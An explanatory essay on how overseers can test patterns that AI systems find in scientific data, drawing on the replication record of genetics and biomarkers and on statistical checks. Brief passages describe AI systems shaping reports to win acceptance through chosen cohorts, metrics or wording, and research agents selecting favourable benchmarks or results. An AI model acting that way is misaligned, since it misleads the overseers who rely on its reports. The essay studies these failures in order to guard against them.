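# Verifying patterns an AI has found when humans cannot check its reasoning

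## What it means to verify a finding without following the reasoning

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can find patterns in scientific data that people cannot confirm by retracing how the systems found them. Pleiades, a model that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA, detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and at first nobody knew which property of the fragments it relied on. Researchers at Goodfire, another company, later traced the signal mainly to the fragments' lengths, which earlier studies had not tied to Alzheimer's. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* cautions that length may track the disease or may only reflect how the data were collected.

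A pattern claim is a statement that some measurable features predict or cause an outcome in a named population. Here the features are fragment lengths, the outcome is Alzheimer's, and the population is people like those in the study. An artifact is a regularity that comes from how people collected, processed or selected the data. If a laboratory ran the patients' blood on one machine and the healthy volunteers' blood on another, a model could score well by detecting which machine was used. The overseer is the person or institution, such as a hospital or drug regulator, that must decide whether to accept an AI's claim. Scalable oversight is researchers' term for methods of judging AI work that humans cannot evaluate directly.

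An overseer can check an AI's claim by confirming each step of the reasoning that led to it. Interpretability tools, which are used to examine a model's internals, and debate between AIs are attempts to make this possible when the steps are too many or too strange to follow. The overseer can also check the claim without following the reasoning, by working out what should be observable if the claim is true and looking for it. Biomedical researchers have long used this second method to test patterns that computers found in their data, and many of the patterns failed.

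Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque when people can't check it by following its reasoning. Paul Humphreys's definition, which *Grounds for trust* (2019) repeats, is that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know every element of the process that bears on whether to believe its output. A process can therefore be more or less opaque, and its opacity can change over time. Pleiades became somewhat less opaque when Goodfire examined it, but the Alzheimer's claim still needed testing.

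### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, an overseer can have a proof checked without following its argument. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check a mathematical argument (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The software confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, which requires no insight into the argument.

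Certifying the proof took a day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes one of several independent checks, in which all 175,187 files compiled and a second, separately written checker accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. Williams notes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. Rubinstein was also writing an explanation for human readers, but on November 22 it was a 265-page working draft that still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Mathematicians could accept the theorem while the explanation was unfinished.

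People still had to check that the theorem in the code was the theorem they cared about, because the software could not do that for them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and zero plus zero equals zero. The post also reports that about 38 of the 290 results OpenAI had published with Lean code came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem at all. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that experts had already vetted the formal statement and that two independent tools matched it to what Alpöge proved.

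A pattern claim has no such checker. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, point out that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms from which a computer could derive a finding; quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are not even consistent with each other. A claim about a blood test also covers people nobody has measured yet, and what their blood will show cannot be deduced from the 81 samples Prima Mente had for training. Those samples may also be mislabelled or unrepresentative, which logic cannot detect. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, treat formal proof as the purest case of built-in verification and ask what could serve as the verifier in fields without it.

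### Discovery and justification

The usual philosophical defence of checking results goes back to Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 separated the context of discovery from the context of justification. Discovery covers how a scientist arrives at an idea, whether by calculation, by accident or, as the chemist August Kekulé said of the structure of benzene, in a dream. Justification covers the evidence that entitles others to believe the idea. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. A neural network's unreadable internal activity is no more a reason to reject a pattern it finds than Kekulé's dream is a reason to reject the structure of benzene.

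The fullest version of this defence is *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* by Duede (2022). Philosophers had been pessimistic about whether opaque models could yield knowledge, while scientists were using them with evident success. Duede argues that the philosophers had looked at the model in isolation and missed what scientists do with its output. In one of Duede's two cases, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others. Its accuracy suggested that the properties were related, so the mathematicians formed a conjecture and found a proof that did not depend on the network. In the second case, geophysicists trained a network to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake, and its predictions led them to physical measures of stress that they could study independently of the network.

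This defence works when scientists can separate the finding from the model. Duede accepts that opacity matters when the model's output is itself the finding, and that good accuracy on data kept out of training usually won't make up for it. A diagnostic score is such an output, because a hospital using Pleiades would depend on the network for every patient. Goodfire's researchers partly separated the Alzheimer's claim from the model. From 2,478 candidate measures of fragment length in particular regions of the genome, they chose 11 and used them to fit a logistic regression, a simple formula whose weights anyone can read. A laboratory could test that formula without running Pleiades.

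High accuracy on past data does not guarantee accuracy on future data. For this reason, *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2025) rejects trusting a model on its record alone, as does Duede, who calls this brute inductivism. Rathkopf builds on computational reliabilism, the theory that a reliable computational process can justify belief in its output even if the process is opaque. *Beyond transparency* (2025) contrasts this theory with the demand for transparency, which makes justification depend on surveying the algorithm's inner workings. Rathkopf adds that reliability belongs to the whole workflow, meaning the model together with the checks scientists use to catch its errors.

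Those checks draw on independent knowledge of the subject, so Rathkopf concludes that such workflows are possible only where the science is already fairly mature. Rathkopf is writing about generative models, whose outputs are whole protein structures or weather maps. Existing knowledge is even less useful for checking a single risk score, because a chemist can notice that a protein is impossible, but nobody can tell that a score of 0.7 is wrong just by looking at it. Verifying a biomarker that no theory predicted has to rely mostly on new data.

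### Tests that depend on the system, and too few tests

Duede's argument depends on someone other than the model justifying the claim. That assumption is weaker than it was in 2022, because an AI agent can now find the pattern, clean the data, choose the test cohort, write the test code and report the score. When an agent does all of this, the evidence comes from the same opaque process as the claim. Mo describes an evaluation of two open-source systems that carry out entire research projects. The evaluators found favourable choices of benchmark, overlap between training and test data, misused metrics and results selected after the fact. A reader of the finished paper could easily miss these problems, and the evaluators needed the code and the logs of the whole run to see them.

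Overseers often lack those records. Of 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces that another person would need to reproduce a run. Most of these systems do computational research, so the figures may not hold for biomedicine. The objection applies mainly to tests that the AI runs or can influence. It is much weaker when a separate team draws blood from new people and applies a formula fixed beforehand.

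The other objection is that separate teams are slow and expensive, and there may be far more claims than anyone can test. Cornelio and colleagues describe a bottleneck in which AI produces hypotheses quickly but experts still evaluate them by hand. Mo extrapolates that the gap between what agents produce and what humans can verify could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. That estimate deserves little weight because it holds human capacity constant and relies on growth in the length of tasks that agents can complete, which is a poor proxy for the number of claims. It is harder to dispute that the gap will grow. AI reviewers could take over part of the checking, but *The Verification Bottleneck* reports that they caught only 21% of the errors in manuscripts. Newer models may do better, but an overseer with a limited budget still has to choose which claims to test,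 and has reason to require stronger evidence for a claim that an AI picked out of thousands than for one that a researcher proposed in advance.

### Four ways a pattern claim can be wrong

What an overseer should test depends on what might have gone wrong with a claim. There are four possibilities, and more than one can apply.

- Chance: a search through enough features will find some that line up with the disease in one sample and nowhere else. Freezing the analysis and then running it on held-out data, which come from the same source but played no part in the search, exposes most of these.
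- Artifact: the regularity is really in the data, and often in the held-out data too, because the same clinic produced both. The overseer has to search for it directly, in the records of how people collected and processed the samples and in the analysis code.
- Failure to carry over: the pattern holds where the AI found it and fades in another hospital, population or year. Replication in an independent cohort, a group that other researchers recruited and measured separately, tests for this.
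- A report shaped to pass the test: if training rewards an AI for getting claims accepted, it may come to favour whichever cohort, metric or wording makes acceptance likely, with or without anything that deserves the name of intent. The best protection is a prospective test, on outcomes that did not yet exist when someone recorded the prediction.

### The statistics in plain words

Goodfire's researchers tested their formula on 25 people from a cohort separate from the 81 in the training data, and reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.78. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing yields 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one person with the disease and one without, and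 an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the formula ranked about 122 of them correctly. On Parkinson's disease data, the formula scored 0.51, close to guessing.

A clinic needs a yes or a no, so it must choose a cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags at that cut-off, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The chance that a flagged person is ill also depends on how common the disease is. If a test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and half the subjects in a study are ill, four out of five people it flags have the disease. Among 1,000 people of whom 50 are ill, the same test flags 40 of them along with 190 healthy people, so only about one flagged person in six has the disease.

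A confidence interval shows how much an estimate might vary depending on who happened to be in the sample. If a study were repeated many times with new samples, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. The interval for the fragment-length formula runs from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.95, which would be excellent. A rival formula, based on chemical marks on the DNA, scored 0.55 with an interval from 0.29 to 0.79. The two intervals overlap, so these figures alone don't establish whether fragment length is the better marker. Confidence intervals also don't account for artifacts. If a clinic had stored the patients' blood longer than the volunteers' and the DNA had broken down in storage, the score would be meaningless, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around it.

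The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real association. With 25 people split about evenly between ill and healthy, a worthless score would land at least as far from 0.5 as 0.78 does, in either direction, roughly one time in fifty, so the p-value is about 0.02. Because this calculation assumes there is no association, it does not give theyet-unknown probability that the claim is false, though people often misread it as a 2% chance of that. The number of worthless scores the AI tried also matters a great deal. An agent that tests 10,000 features unrelated to a disease will find about 500 with p-values below 0.05, the customary threshold.

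Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose a marker's true AUROC is 0.70. By the standard approximation, a test on 25 people would reach the 0.05 threshold only about four times in ten, so a failure would be weak evidence against the marker. A test on 100 people, half of them ill, would reach it about 95 times in a hundred.

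## What the record of biomarkers and genetic associations teaches

Around 2000, medical journals regularly reported that some common genetic variant raised the risk of a disease. Researchers had compared patients with healthy people at one or a few places in the genome where people often differ, and had found one version more often among the patients. In *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (2002), Hirschhorn and colleagues counted more than 600 such findings. Of the 166 associations that researchers had studied at least three times, only 6 replicated consistently.

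That is under 4%, but the other 160 were not necessarily false. Well over half of them turned up again in at least one more study. Some of these were probably real, since small studies often miss real effects. Others probably recurred through luck or because journals preferred positive results. Readers of the literature could not tell the real associations from the false ones.

Even when an effect was real, later studies tended to find a smaller one. In *Replication validity of genetic association studies* (2001), Ioannidis and colleagues examined 370 studies of 36 associations by meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. The first study of an association often gave a stronger effect than the later ones, and its result correlated only modestly with theirs. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* covers psychiatry, neurology and four diseases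 from outside those fields. It includes 256 cases in which a first study reported a significant effect and a meta-analysis confirmed it. The first study overstated the effect by more than half in 150 of those cases, and reported an effect more than twice as large as the meta-analysis did in 97.

Selection alone can make a first estimate larger than later ones, though bias and real differences between populations can too. Suppose a variant's true effect is 1 unit, and a study is so small that the standard error of its estimate is also 1 unit. To pass the 0.05 threshold, the estimate has to be about 2 units. Any such study that reports the variant as a risk will therefore give an estimate about twice the true effect or more, even if the researchers are honest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. An AI that ranks thousands of features and reports the best one selects in the same way,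 so its estimate will probably be too high even if the pattern is real.

### The depression genes

Researchers in those years could afford to examine only a few variants, so they chose candidate genes, which a theory of the disease suggested were involved. For depression the favourite was SLC6A4, which carries the instructions for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants block. Early studies gave inconsistent results. Then, in 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that people with a short version of one stretch of the gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. By July 2018 their paper had been cited more than 8,000 times.

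Studies published from 2000 to 2009 on how candidate genes interact with the environment showed warning signs. Their median sample was 345 people. 96% of the new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate them. The failed attempts also had larger samples than the successful ones, though larger samples are more likely to detect an effect when it is real.

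Geneticists eventually re-examined the 18 genes that depression researchers had studied most, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people and an analysis plan registered in advance. They tried several definitions of depression and found no clear evidence that variants in these genes were associated with it, either in general or only among people who had lived through trauma or poverty. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. The geneticists also showed that errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain the result.

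The original studies had been far too small. In a later genome-wide search of about 480,000 people, the strongest single variant multiplied the odds of depression by only 1.044. Even at the lenient 0.05 significance threshold, detecting an effect of that size four times out of five takes about 34,100 people, roughly a hundred times the typical candidate-gene sample.

Researchers had proposed these genes in advance for sensible biological reasons, which should have made the findings more reliable than the output of a blind search. In practice, the theory helped supporters defend the findings when replications failed. They could suggest that the effect appeared only under stress, or that a different variant in the same gene was responsible. Thousands of studies followed up these ideas.

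### How genetics repaired itself

Cheaper technology let geneticists stop limiting their studies to candidate genes. In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), they test many variants across the genome, one by one, for association with a trait. At a significance threshold of 0.05, testing a million variants with no association with the trait would produce about 50,000 false positives.

Geneticists limited false findings by dividing 0.05 by a million, which gives the now standard significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. The divisor is a million even when a study covers several million variants, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the tests overlap. At this threshold, a scan of variants with no link to the trait yields a false finding about one time in twenty.

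By the standard approximation, a study needs only about five times as many people to keep the same chance of detecting a given effect at the stricter threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸ as at 0.05. For the strongest depression variant, it needs about 172,000 people instead of 34,100. No clinic can recruit that many patients, so research groups pooled their results in consortia. UK Biobank, which enrolled about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, let many teams work on the same large sample.

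Journals also came to expect replication before publication. Researchers usually scan a million variants in one sample, select between ten and a thousand, and then test only those in new people. This also corrects for the winner's curse if they estimate the effect size from the second sample alone. Many teams combine the two samples instead, which brings some of the exaggeration back.

Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, measured how often genetic associations replicate. They collected 332 GWAS papers on measurable traits in which researchers had attempted replication, and found 100 with a suitable design and enough published detail to assess. Those papers covered 1,652 independent locations in the genome, of which 793 (48%) replicated at the 0.05 threshold. If all the findings had been false, about 80 would have passed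 by chance.

The original effect sizes implied that 91% of the associations would replicate, but 48% did. Those effect sizes were too high, and correcting them for the winner's curse lowered the expected rate to 54%. Palmer and Pe'er then looked at the 39 papers that had attempted replication in people of the same continental ancestry and had accurately reported how many people they tested at each genetic location. In these papers, the corrected prediction was 458 replications out of 707, and the actual number was 457, or 65%. About as many associations failed to replicate as one would expect if the effects were real and the follow-up samples were limited in size.

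The other papers did worse than predicted, partly because some teams had looked for the effect in people of a different ancestry. A scan often picks out a variant that is only near the one that affects the trait, and populations differ in which nearby variants people inherit together. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, likewise conclude that the winner's curse often cannot account for the whole shortfall. The 65% also comes from the better-reported papers and from teams replicating their own work, so it is probably near the best the field achieves.

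### Blood markers under retest

Nobody has an equally clean figure for biomarkers, but the retests that exist are discouraging. *Increasing the reproducibility of fluid biomarker studies in neurodegenerative studies* (Mattsson-Carlgren, Palmqvist and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to replicate 94 blood proteins that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's disease. Nine had significant effects, and some of those were in the opposite direction from the original finding. In another attempt, researchers retested 35 proteins linked to amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and replicated two of the links.

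Sometimes the cause of a failed replication is known. One team reported that a fragment of the protein cystatin C in spinal fluid distinguished multiple sclerosis from other neurological disorders with 100% specificity. A second team could not reproduce this result and noted that the fragment forms when a laboratory stores samples at −20 °C instead of −80 °C. The original pattern could have been real in the data but unrelated to the disease.

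Highly cited biomarker studies also tend to report stronger associations than larger studies of the same markers. Ioannidis and Panagiotou (2011), in *Comparison of Effect Sizes Associated With Biomarkers*, took biomarker studies published in 24 leading journals and cited more than 400 times, and kept the 35 for which a meta-analysis of the same association existed. They compared relative risks, which measure how much more common an outcome is in people with the marker than in people without it. In 30 of the 35 cases, the highly cited study reported a stronger effect than the largest study of the same marker. In three of the other five, the highly cited study was itself the largest.

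Some of the gaps were very large. A study of 150 people found a relative risk of 27.7 for vascular disease in people with high homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, but the largest study found 1.29. For mutations in the gene BRCA1 and colon cancer, the relative risk fell from 4.11 to 0.97, which means no added risk. A few markers held up, including a variant of the prothrombin gene that roughly triples the risk of clots in the veins.

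Of the 35 associations, 15 were statistically significant in the largest study and 32 in the meta-analysis. Ioannidis and Panagiotou trust the largest studies more, because a meta-analysis usually includes the famous study and misses unpublished negative results. But meta-analyses also have more power to detect small effects, so many of the associations are most likely real and weak. Researchers kept citing the stronger claims. The famous papers had a median of 645 citations, compared with 79 for the largest studies.

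It is also not obvious what should replicate when a biomarker is a signature, which combines many measurements into one score. *Analyzing biomarker discovery* (Forouzandeh, Rutar et al., 2022) describes two well-known gene signatures for breast cancer, one of 70 genes and one of 76, that shared only three genes. It also cites a calculation that each study would need several thousand patients to guarantee even a 50% overlap.

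The 70-gene signature nonetheless became MammaPrint, a test that several clinical guidelines recommend. When the expression of hundreds of genes rises and falls together with the course of a cancer, two studies can pick different genes and both produce a useful score. Overseers should therefore check whether a signature's score predicts the outcome in new patients. It matters much less whether a second search would choose the same genes, unless the claim is that those particular genes drive the disease.

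### How few markers reach the clinic

Reviews often repeat that fewer than 1% of published biomarkers enter clinical practice. Considine (2019), in *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease*, takes the figure from earlier literature, and *A scoping review of factors influencing the implementation of liquid biopsy*, a 2025 review of blood tests for cancer, repeats it. The estimate goes back at least to a trade press article, *In Two Studies, Encyclopedic Information on Biomarkers* (Breindl, 2012), which reported that about 100 of 150,000 published markers had reached the clinic. That is about 0.07%, though both counts are plainly rough.

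*An original study assessing biomarker success rate in breast cancer recurrence* (Savva, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2024) searched the literature from 1940 to 2023 and identified 2,437 markers that researchers had linked to the return of breast cancer. Guidelines or regulators recommended 23 of them, or 0.94%. Leaving out markers first published in 2017 or later, which have had little time to gain acceptance, raises the share to 1.42%.

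The 99% of markers that stalled were not necessarily false, since 77% of them had appeared in only one paper and so had no published second test. Savva and colleagues also counted variants of a marker separately, which makes the success rate look lower. Results were better in a broader sample of 107 molecular diagnostic tests that researchers described in 2006. Ten years later, 28 had made some progress toward clinical use, though only 4 of the 44 protein-based tests had.

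Diamandis (2012), in *The failure of protein cancer biomarkers to reach the clinic*, divides the failures among cancer markers in the blood into three groups:

- Fraud, which is rare, although cases such as the Duke University cancer trials drew wide attention.
- True discoveries that are not useful enough. The marker replicates, but it does not change what doctors do.
- False discoveries, whose original performance nobody can reproduce because of flaws in the samples, the measurements or the analysis.

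Diamandis considers true but unhelpful markers the largest group. One example is p53, a protein that suppresses tumours. A search for p53 and breast cancer prognosis returned 1,470 papers, most of which confirmed that p53 helps predict a patient's outlook. Doctors seldom used it, however, because the information was too weak to justify withholding treatment from anyone. Another marker, B7-H4, detected ovarian cancer, but no better than an existing test, and the company that discovered it decided not to sell it.

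Tests used to screen healthy people have to be especially accurate. Diamandis suggests that a screening test for ovarian cancer would need at least 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, and even then only about one in ten women who tested positive would have the disease.

Diamandis gives no count for the three groups, and the claim about which is largest may not hold outside cancer. The Alzheimer's retests suggest that many of the blood proteins linked to that disease were false discoveries. The division is still useful to an overseer, because more replication can expose a false discovery but cannot make a weak marker worth using. It also shows that official recommendation is a generous measure of success. For example, Savva and colleagues include p53 among their 23 recommended markers.

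### Why biomarkers improved less than genetics

Inherited DNA is unusually easy to study because illness and diet do not change it. According to *A Practical Roadmap for Clinical Translation of Metabolic Biomarkers* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), the small molecules that metabolic markers measure are much less stable. Diet, time of day, exercise, stress and sample handling can shift their levels as much as a disease does. Illness and its treatment also change the blood, so a difference between patients and healthy people may be a consequence of being ill and not help predict who will become ill.

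Kim and colleagues argue that researchers should drop a marker early if it cannot survive routine handling in a clinic. Attempts to rescue it with statistical corrections or more complex models often move the problem elsewhere. They say most markers fail at later stages, when other laboratories measure them and researchers try them in outside cohorts and check whether they improve decisions.

Protein results are also harder to pool than genetic ones. Two laboratories that test for the same genetic variant can combine their results directly, but protein tests from different manufacturers don't always measure the same proteins, which can limit replication. *Plasma proteomics of APOE genotype* (2026) describes a search in UK Biobank for proteins whose levels vary with APOE, the best-known risk gene for Alzheimer's. For volunteers aged 40 to 50, the second cohort's test covered only 59.4% of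 the proteins found in the first, so the researchers could not try to replicate the rest.

Without pooling, many studies remain small. Considine cites an estimate that a study with 50 patients and 50 healthy people has only a 15% chance of finding a true marker when the disease is a mixture of subtypes. Biomarker researchers also have no equivalent of the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold. A genome scan tests a known list of variants in a standard way, so geneticists could agree on how many tests to correct for. Someone building a blood signature can combine measurements, move cut-offs and redefine the patient group, so the number of possible analyses has no natural limit.

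Some recent biomarker studies have copied the geneticists' methods. *Large-scale Plasma Proteomic Profiling Unveils Novel Diagnostic Biomarkers and Pathways*, from 2025, covers nearly 7,000 proteins in 1,270 people with Alzheimer's and 2,096 without. The study used separate discovery and replication stages followed by a meta-analysis, and 416 proteins passed. This is far stronger evidence than a single small study, although passing was easier than the design suggests. A protein's association with the disease had to have the same direction in both stages, but the strict statistical test came in the meta-analysis, so a strong discovery result could help a protein pass.

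Fewer findings pass when the new data must meet a strict threshold by themselves. *Biomarker identification for Alzheimer's disease*, also from 2025, used genetic variants that raise or lower a protein as a stand-in for the protein itself, which avoids most of the problems with handling blood. Of 24 candidates, 7 passed in independent data at a threshold corrected for 24 tests. Some of the other 17 may be real effects that the second dataset was too small to confirm.

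The two fields also have different goals. A variant that raises the odds of depression by 4.4% counts as a success in genetics because it may point to the biology of the disease, but it would be useless as a test for a patient. The 65% replication rate for genome scans and the 1% of markers that reach the clinic therefore measure different things. It is fairer to compare how findings in each field did when retested, and the older blood markers also did much worse on that measure.

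### How far the record applies to AI

The reviews mostly concern patterns that people chose to look for, one or a few at a time. No comparable count of failures exists for patterns that AI systems found, so an overseer can use the old failure rates as a starting point but not as a forecast.

An AI can search far more patterns than a research group can, but genetics shows that a huge search can still give reliable results if someone knows how many tests were run. Compared with a single test, the sample has to be about five times as large to allow for a million tests, and only about seven times as large for a billion. Tests are easy to count in a genome scan. But when an agent tries one patient group, then another, then a new combination of proteins, nobody will know how many tests it ran unless its operators log every attempt.

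Good logs could make AI research more trustworthy than the literature it learned from. Much of the damage in the candidate-gene years came from unpublished negative results, and an agent can report its failures with almost no effort. It can also rerun an analysis on every public dataset that measures the same things, which few human teams have had time to do. But these advantages depend on having enough data. Pleiades had only 81 training samples, and Goodfire's researchers tested their formula on 25 people. Those samples are closer in size to those of candidate-gene studies than to those of modern genetics.

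Larger samples would not remove artifacts, though. Kim and colleagues warn that machine-learning models can learn the quirks of a particular cohort and then fail elsewhere. Bigger datasets and stricter thresholds reduce errors due to chance, so as AI systems work with them, a larger share of the systems' false findings will probably be artifacts.

An overseer can use these differences to decide how much initial confidence to give an AI's claim. A claim from a logged search of a very large sample, with stable measurements and a separate replication, deserves about as much confidence as geneticists give a genome-wide finding. A new blood marker from one cohort, with no record of what else the AI tried, should be treated like the 94 Alzheimer's proteins, of which only about one in ten had any significant effect when retested.

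## Stating the claim and setting how much evidence it needs

Before testing a pattern that an AI reports, an overseer has to turn the report into a claim that could fail. For example, an AI may report that fragment length "is associated with" Alzheimer's disease. No result could contradict that, because it leaves open whose blood was tested, how fragment length was measured and how strong the association is. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) breaks a hypothesis into the variables, the relationship between them and the context in which it holds, and pairs it with a null hypothesis, which describes what would be true if that relationship did not exist. A claim about a pattern also needs a direction, a minimum size and a result that would refute it.

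The fragment-length claim might become that the 11-measure formula ranks people whose brain scans show Alzheimer's above those whose scans don't, with an AUROC of at least 0.70. It would apply to people aged 60 to 80 whom doctors refer to a memory clinic, using plasma frozen within two hours. If a laboratory tested this on 100 people with the disease and 100 without, an AUROC of 0.62 or lower would refute the claim, because by the standard approximation the whole 95% interval would lie below 0.70. An AUROC of 0.77 or higher would confirm it, and anything in between would leave it open. Goodfire's test on 25 people had an interval from 0.56 to 0.95, so it could neither confirm nor refute the claim.

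If a claim doesn't state the size of an effect, two compatible results can look opposed. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two AI agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both agents succeeded, using defensible choices about whom to include, what to adjust for and how to score depression. The first estimated that depression scores, which range from 0 to 27, were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre. That difference is negligible, despite a p-value of 0.0006. The second agent's interval, in the same units, runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. If the claim had specified a difference of at least half a point, both analyses would have refuted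 it.

The overseer also has to establish whether the claim is about prediction or cause, because a drug target requires a causal link, while a diagnostic test only has to predict. People with little vitamin D may tend to be more depressed only because depressed people go outside less, but vitamin D levels would still help predict depression. The claim that raising vitamin D relieves depression is causal, and a trial of supplements could refute it even if the prediction held. Fa and Culjak, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, point out that causal conclusions rest on assumptions about how the data arose, which cannot be tested with the same correlations.

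### How many accepted findings are real

The chance that an accepted finding is true depends partly on how many of the patterns tested were real to begin with, as Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed with a short formula. Let R be the prior odds: the number of real patterns among those tested, divided by the number of false ones. Let α be the false-positive rate and β the chance that a test misses a real pattern, so that 1−β is the power. For every false pattern tested there are R real ones. The tests accept α of the false patterns and (1−β)R of the real ones, so the share of accepted findings that are true is

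(1−β)R / ((1−β)R + α)

*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) gives an example of 1,000 tests, 100 of which concern real effects. At a power of 0.8, the tests detect 80 real effects and give 45 false positives, so 36% of the discoveries are false. If half the tests concerned real effects, only about 6% of the discoveries would be false.

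The odds that a pattern is real can be far lower in an AI's search. Suppose the AI tests 1,000,000 patterns, of which 100 are real, so R is about 0.0001. With α at 0.05 and power at 0.8, 80 real patterns pass along with 49,995 false ones. Other researchers then retest the patterns that passed in new people, with the same α and power, and drop those that fail. Each round of retesting keeps 80% of the real patterns and 5% of the false ones.

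| Stage | Real patterns left | False patterns left | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own test | 80 | 49,995 | 0.16% |
| First replication | 64 | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| Second replication | 51 | 125 | 29% |
| Third replication | 41 | 6 | 87% |

Requiring every replication to show a difference in the direction the AI reported removes more false patterns. A difference in either direction can pass an ordinary test at the 0.05 level, so a false pattern has only a 2.5% chance of passing in the reported direction. With this rule, the three replications would leave about one false pattern instead of six.

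Small replications help much less. If each had a power of only 0.2, fewer than one real pattern would survive alongside the six false ones. The number of attempts matters too. In *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) calculated how likely a pattern is to be real when only some of the studies testing it succeed. At prior odds of 0.0001 and a power of 0.8, a pattern that reaches significance in at least three of ten studies has a 0.9% chance of being real. By their formula, that chance passes 70% only if at least six of the ten succeed. An overseer who is told only that three studies succeeded can't tell whether there were three attempts or ten.

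### Correcting for the number of patterns tried

The alternative to repeated testing is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so geneticists testing a million variants at an α of 5% use a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. This holds the family-wise error rate, the chance of accepting even one false pattern, to 5%.

Many searches don't need that much caution. If following up on findings takes little effort, an overseer may accept a list on which one in twenty is false. Methods that control the false discovery rate limit the expected share of accepted findings that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. It accepts every finding up to the last one whose p-value is within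 its limit.

Suppose ten patterns have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.04 and five values above 0.05. Bonferroni sets one limit of 0.005 and accepts only the first pattern. Benjamini–Hochberg sets rising limits, starting with 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, and accepts the first four. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) explains that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee requires p-values that are independent or positively dependent. A variant of the procedure allows any dependence, but for a million tests its limits are about 14 times stricter.

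Both corrections divide by the number of tests, so they are too lenient if the count omits patterns the AI tried and abandoned.

### What strictness and replication cost

The table below compares ways of handling the same million patterns. Here n is the number of people one study needs for a power of 0.8 at the 0.05 threshold. The figures use the standard approximation and assume that all real effects are equally strong and that the tests are independent.

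| Design | People | Real patterns found, of 100 | False patterns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four studies in turn, each at 0.05 | 4n | 41 | 6 |
| One study at 5 × 10⁻⁸ | n | fewer than 1 | 0.05 |
| One study at 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4n | 56 | 0.05 |
| One study at 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5n | 79 | 0.05 |
| One study, Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 4n | 84 | 4 |

Applying the strict threshold to the original sample loses almost every real pattern. But with the same total number of people, one large study keeps more real patterns than four small ones, because a real pattern that narrowly fails one small study is rejected however well it did in the others. Two-stage genetic studies have a similar problem. *Robust joint analysis allowing for model uncertainty in two-stage genetic association studies* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2011) reports that analysing each stage separately often loses efficiency. In simulated arthritis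 data, *Joint analysis of case-parents trio and unrelated case-control designs* found more variants near the true genes by combining the stages, even though the combined test had a slightly stricter threshold.

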